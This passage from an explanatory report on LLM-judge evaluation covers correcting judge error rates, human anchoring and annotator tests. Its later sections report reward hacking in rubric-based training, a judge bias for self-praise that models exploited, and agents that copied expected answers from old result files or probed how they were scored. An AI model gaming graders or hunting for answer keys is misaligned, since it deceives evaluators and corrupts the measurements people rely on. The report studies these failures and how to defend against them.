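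In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that ruled out a tie. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model made the interval too wide to be useful, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (J = 0.09).

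PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. When a judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, which were replaced here by the answer key. It may therefore have overstated the lead because the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma more than the other questions did.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the estimates differ. In biology they clearly did, at 0.09 and 0.38. In mathematics they were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still gave Gemma a false deficit of 8.9 points. When two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in the judge's error rates between them can produce a false winner.

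An evaluator can justify reusing error rates only if the judge, its prompt and the type of task are unchanged, and labelled outputs from the old and new models show similar error rates. Checking this means labelling some outputs from each new model, so reuse saves only part of the labelling work. If the error rates are the same, the correction widens the gaps between models' scores but doesn't change their order, so an evaluator who cares only about the ranking doesn't need it.

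Replacing the judge takes less work than adding a model because the human labels are still valid. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a new judge can change the scores of identical outputs, so the old error rates no longer apply. To estimate new ones, the evaluator only has to run the new judge on the labelled outputs.

Whether the standard formulas apply also depends on how evaluators chose the sample. The formulas don't apply if, for example, evaluators collect more human votes on the pairs of models that look closest so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of PPI for rankings based on votes collected in this way.

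### What happens when the human labels are wrong

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, the corrected score is too, and the size of the error depends partly on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the judge.

The running example shows the effect of anchoring, using hypothetical figures. Of 1,000 outputs, 462 are good, and the judge wrongly passes 162 of the 538 bad ones. If reviewers see the judge's verdicts and accept half of these false passes, but make no other mistakes, they label 81 bad outputs as good. This raises the number labelled good from 462 to 543.

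Measured against these labels, the judge's specificity rises from 70% to 82%, and its sensitivity from 95% to 96%. The corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.8235 − 1) / (0.9574 + 0.8235 − 1) = 54.2%,

not 46.2%. PPI gives the same answer, because the judge now appears to be 5.8 points too generous instead of 13.8.

The table compares this with other kinds of human error. In the second row, reviewers grade without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they pass 10% of bad outputs and fail 5% of good ones.

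| Human labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All correct | 95% | 70% | 46.2% |
| Independent mistakes | 88% | 67% | 49.2% |
| Half of the judge's false passes accepted | 96% | 82% | 54.2% |
| Every verdict accepted | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

Independent mistakes make the judge look less accurate than it is, which may prompt the evaluator to investigate. Anchored mistakes make it look more accurate than it is, so J appears higher and the interval is narrower. With 200 anchored labels, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 61% and exclude the true rate. Adding more anchored labels would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong rate.

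An evaluator who knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for independent mistakes. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the human labels in the second row gives (0.4923 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 46.2%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's true error rates in the same way. That method requires the reviewer's and the judge's mistakes to be independent given the output's true quality, a condition that anchoring violates.

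Hiding the automated judge's verdicts from reviewers guards against anchoring, but their mistakes may still not be independent, because both may miss the same subtle errors. If competent panels disagree about what counts as good, the corrected score estimates how often the panel that graded the sample would pass the outputs.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a judge is good enough to use instead of recruiting another human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

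The evaluator leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether that annotator or the judge agrees more with the remaining annotators. Suppose Ana and Ben pass an output, Cara fails it and the judge passes it. When Cara is left out, the judge matches both Ana and Ben while Cara matches neither, so the judge wins. When Ana is left out, she and the judge both match Ben but not Cara, and the tie counts as a win for both.

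Over all the items, this gives the share on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if

judge's share > person's share − ε,

and the result is statistically significant after a correction for running several tests. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε lowers the threshold for the judge because it costs less than a human. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge can therefore "beat" an expert while agreeing with the other experts less often than that expert does. If the expert's share is 85%, the judge's must be significantly above 65%.

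Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on 10 datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations. On SummEval, no LLM passed until the prompt included worked examples. Only some of the nine passes involved grading AI outputs, because the datasets also cover other kinds of labelling, such as labelling restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions. Newer models might pass more often.

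A judge can pass the test and still give biased scores. The test rewards agreement with the group of annotators, so the ideal judge for yes/no labels would always predict the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong. When failures are rare, even a judge that approves every output can pass the test, because it agrees with careful annotators almost as often as they agree with one another. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such imbalanced data. Evaluators still need to correct the overall score from a judge that has passed.

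### Finding the source of a grader's bias

If a judge's scores differ from people's, the evaluator may want to know whether it is strict with everyone, favours one model or disagrees only on certain questions. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate these effects together in one statistical model. In a simple version, each score depends on

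overall average + grader's severity + quality of the AI system + this grader's leaning towards this system.

The sum is a position on a continuous scale, and estimated cut-off points convert it into a mark, for example from 1 to 10. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If the range for a judge's severity lies entirely below zero, there is strong evidence that it marks more strictly than average. To test for self-preference, the evaluator has judges from two model families grade outputs from both families and checks whether each judge favours its own family.

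Evaluators can extend the statistical model to account for answer length, individual questions and groups of graders. With several human graders and several LLM judges, the model estimates an average for each group and how far each grader differs from it. For graders who have given few marks, it also draws on marks from the rest of their group, which makes their estimates more stable.

The model can also help explain low agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity from the model's predictions. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but some had graded more harshly than others.

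All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the estimates but not how large these biases are in practice. The model also can't establish which grader is right. If two judges each favour their own model family, it can measure the difference between them, but the evaluator needs a trusted reference, usually human grades, to measure each judge's bias.

The choice of effects also matters, because a single severity term can misrepresent a judge. The judge in the running example gives 60% to a system that should score 46% and 88.5% to one that should score 90%. It is too lenient with the first and slightly too strict with the second, so the model would need a separate severity term for each system.

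## How models and developers adapt to the grader

Corrections based on a calibration set assume that a judge's error rates stay the same, but these rates often change once the judge's scores influence the system it grades. Developers use scores to train models, rewrite prompts and choose between versions. At each step, they keep whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well by mistake. A grading error that once affected a few outputs can then become common.

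### Gaming and unintended selection

Some of this adaptation is deliberate. A developer may read a judge's prompt and tailor answers to it, and an agent may search for the answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract-analysis tasks, but the same system passed only 68.1% without file access. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored.

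A badly written task exposed the copying. It required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious contract violation, which an honest analysis would not do, so a pass meant the agent had seen the answer. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible tasks, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Selection can have a similar effect without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts, and chance variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 5.6 points above their true average. Retesting it on new tasks will remove this advantage. But if one prompt produces wording that the judge overrates, it will also do well on the new tasks, as long as the same judge grades them.

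Software faults can also affect which prompt a system selects. In an early version of Wahi's system, one LLM judged code and another rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, which lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the useless prompt.

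### How a score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%

Wahi's system also learned to match a judge's wording. Its agents checked contract clauses, quoted any text that broke the rules and explained the problem. An LLM judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, and a second LLM, the optimiser, kept rewriting the agents' prompt to raise the score. Eventually the prompt required every explanation to begin with a standard preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents were no more precise at finding violations.

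The first figure may have been too low. Wahi also found that the judge could reject a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase, so some of the newly accepted explanations may have deserved to pass all along. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each score came from a single run.

Testing on cases the optimiser hasn't seen is a common safeguard. On Wahi's largest set, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are good evidence that the optimiser hadn't just memorised the training cases, but weaker evidence of real improvement. An LLM judge graded both groups, and wording that raises the judge's scores would work equally well on unseen cases.

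A better judge would leave less to exploit, but Wahi found it hard to improve one. Wahi worked on a different judge, which rated the code quality of 54 repositories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its rating exactly matched the reference label in each of six rounds. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
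|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Extra checking steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that making the judge give its reasons first helped, but rewording the rubric did not. The evidence is thin, since the last round had only three more matches than the first. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39.

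The final prompt matched the engineers on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune it. If the full set includes those 15, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39 labels (41%). Tuning a judge on a small sample can therefore make it look much better than it is.

### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

Training can exploit a judge's errors more thoroughly than prompt changes can. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, an LLM judge marks them against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

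In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

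Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three outside judges rejected / weight of all new credits.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A test before training would not have predicted the high rates with GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with the majority of the outside judges on 82.9% of medical criteria.

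The judge gave false credit in three ways, each accounting for roughly a third of the cases. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted something the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

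The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The model could gain marks by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and lost little if some were false or irrelevant. Mahmoud and colleagues say this explanation rests on correlations. They also ran each training set-up only once, and the preferences judged without a rubric came from LLMs, which have their own biases.

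### What reduces reward hacking

One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria at each training step. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, used the same shortened rubric for all answers to a question at that step, so their scores remained comparable. Every 20 steps, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently graded answers to separate test questions.

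Without dropout, the independent score on the medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table shows the independent scores for the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
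|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary science training at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the late average with dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score shows no peak and the independent judge costs 20 times as much. Dropping related criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. These comparisons also rest on one run per condition.

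Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't need a second judge. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of when the outside judges' score peaked. With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising long after the signal peaked.

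Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one LLM write flawed answers that still got full marks and another revise the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Training with them gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

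*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. An LLM-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

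Across 150 such questions, an attacker who could read the rubrics exploited 8% to 26% of them, depending on which LLM wrote the rubrics. On 45 especially hard questions, the rate was 36% to 98%. The attacker exploited none of the rubrics based on a checked list of what an honest answer could and couldn't claim. Even when three of the LLMs were told to reward faithful use of evidence, 22% to 49% of their rubrics for the hard questions were exploitable.

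The measured rates also depend on which judge decides that an answer is dishonest. With three different LLMs as judges, the exploitation rates for one set of 45 rubrics and attacks were 33%, 67% and 76%.

### Whether hiding the grader helps

Keeping a rubric secret makes it harder for a developer to tailor answers to it, but a model in training can learn from scores alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a known bias to a judge, a bonus for one of four irrelevant features: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers tried each bonus on two kinds of task.

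The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was reinforcing the feature even without the bonus. In the other two cases, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover the bonus in time.

Hiding a grader may work better against people who see few scores. A field called strategic classification studies how people adapt to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who open or close credit cards to improve their credit scores. In the standard model, which Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, sets out, the decision-maker announces a rule. Each person then makes the change that maximises

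value of the resulting decision − cost of making the change.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when the rule is secret. They define the price of opacity as

error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a disclosed rule,

where both rules allow for gaming. If the price is positive, disclosure gives more accurate decisions. They were the first to show that it can be positive, according to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024).

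Hiding a grading rule can backfire because developers still try to adapt to it but may guess wrong. Suppose an evaluator expects every developer to gain 10 marks by using the grader's preferred format, and so raises the pass mark from 70 to 80. A system that deserves 75 would get 85 if its developer knew the format. If the format is secret and the developer guesses wrong, the system gets 75 and fails, even though it is good enough to pass.

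People may also adapt to old versions of a rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) prove in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that this can greatly increase the decision-maker's mistakes. In some cases, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Here γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher the longer people remember old rules. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 10. The proof covers only worst cases, so typical results may be much better.

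### Why a random rule can work better than a secret one

Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose telling people which rules are possible but choosing one at random for each decision. Suppose passing is worth 10 points to a developer, and gaming either of two rules takes effort equivalent to 6 points. If the evaluator always uses the same known rule, gaming it yields a net gain of 4 points. If the evaluator picks between the two at random, gaming is not worthwhile, because gaming one rule brings an average of 5 points for 6 points of effort, and gaming both brings 10 for 12.

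Randomising between two grading rules helps only when gaming a rule takes a moderate amount of effort. If gaming each rule takes 2 units of effort, the developer will game both, and if it takes 11, the developer won't game even a fixed rule.

Geary and Gouk tested choosing randomly between rules, using data on house prices, credit and card fraud and simulated people who gamed the rules. At the levels of gaming difficulty where randomising helped most, choosing randomly between two rules raised accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best fixed rule. Using more than two rules added little.

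A secret fixed rule at first did as well as a randomly drawn one, or better, but its advantage disappeared when people shared their results. On the card-fraud data, this took fewer than 100 shared results, even though 5% of them were wrong. People can use shared results to work out which fixed rule is in use, but not which rule a random draw will pick next.

Parts of this theory fit AI evaluation well. Developers want high scores, changing a system costs them something, and they can pool results from leaderboards and repeated submissions. A developer who trains against a judge doesn't even need to pool results, because a single run produces thousands of scores. Other parts fit less well:

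- The simulated people knew which rules were possible and had to work out only which one was in use. A developer facing an unfamiliar LLM judge knows much less and might need far more than 100 results.
- The theory assumes that each person weighs costs and benefits. Training reinforces whatever scored well, without any decision to game the rule.
- The standard model treats every change as gaming. A developer who responds to a grader may also make a system better.
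- Many of the tricks that work on LLM judges, such as adding headings or stock phrases, cost a model almost nothing, so it can satisfy every possible rule at once.

The last difference may help explain why rubric dropout had a limited effect. With about half the criteria dropped at each step, the independent science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Randomising also means that two identical outputs can get different grades, which matters more for a decision about one output than for an average over many.

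### The case for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law article about automated decisions, argue that organisations exaggerate the danger of gaming. In their view, disclosure makes gaming seriously worse only if four conditions hold:

1. The criteria are imperfect substitutes for what the decision-maker wants to measure.
2. The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
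3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

All four can hold for an LLM judge that rewards stock phrases, so the argument is weaker there than for many of the decisions Cofone and Strandburg discuss. The argument is stronger for graders that check the outcome directly. If a grader looks for a reservation in an airline's database, telling developers about the check gives them little to exploit, as long as the agent can't tamper with the database.

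Disclosure can also help developers make real improvements. Podimata distinguishes changes that make someone better qualified, such as studying more, from changes that only make them look better, such as moving to a school where it is easier to rank highly. If developers learn that a medical rubric rewards safety warnings, they might train a model to recognise dangerous drug combinations or have it add the same disclaimer to every answer. A rubric that names the specific danger does more to encourage real improvement than one that asks for "appropriate warnings".

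Outsiders can find a grader's errors more easily when they can see how it works. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers have interests of their own and may use the risk of gaming as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An evaluator might, for example, keep a judge secret because its verdicts are poor. Secrecy about results causes similar problems, as with OpenAI's unpublished labels for SWE-Bench Pro.

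Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different information to different audiences. The public could see error rates, which would do little to help anyone game the system, while auditors see more sensitive details. An AI evaluator could publish its criteria and the grader's error rates, give auditors the full prompt and verdicts, and keep the current test questions and answers private.

### What fresh human grades can add

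Human reviewers can catch reward hacking if they notice problems that the automated judge misses. But training against that judge can produce long, orderly and confident answers, and hurried reviewers may favour those features too. If they do, a human audit will agree with the judge and miss the decline in quality.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for self-praise, its score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7% before training to 23.7% afterwards. Its score on a separate writing benchmark also fell, from 4.5 to 3.9. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, its score hardly changed (10.3 before and 10.5 after). The researchers suspect that this LLM, the second evaluator, shared some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit.

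Reviewers who use the training rubric can also miss whatever it leaves out. The outside judges in Mahmoud's study changed their overall preference when they graded without the rubric, and people might too. An audit should therefore include some grading without the rubric and checks of individual facts, which depend less on style.

The sample also has to come from the current model. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and 46.2% of a model's outputs are good. The developer trains the model against this judge. The share of good outputs stays the same, but the bad ones become more convincing, and the judge now passes 60% of them. The pass rate rises from 60% to 76.2%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives

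(0.762 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 71%,

an apparent improvement of about 25 points when nothing has improved.

A fresh sample of 200 outputs would expose the problem if reviewers graded it accurately and without seeing the judge's verdicts. They would find about 108 bad outputs, of which the judge would fail only about 43, compared with the 75 expected from its old error rate. But if the same bad outputs fooled both the reviewers and the judge, the reviewers would label about 78% of the sample as good, and the audit would seem to confirm the improvement.

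Even an independent audit becomes less useful if developers keep choosing the version that scores best on it, because the reviewers' preferences then shape the system too. An evaluator can use one set of human grades to guide development and collect a separate set for the final measurement, using new questions and, if possible, different reviewers.
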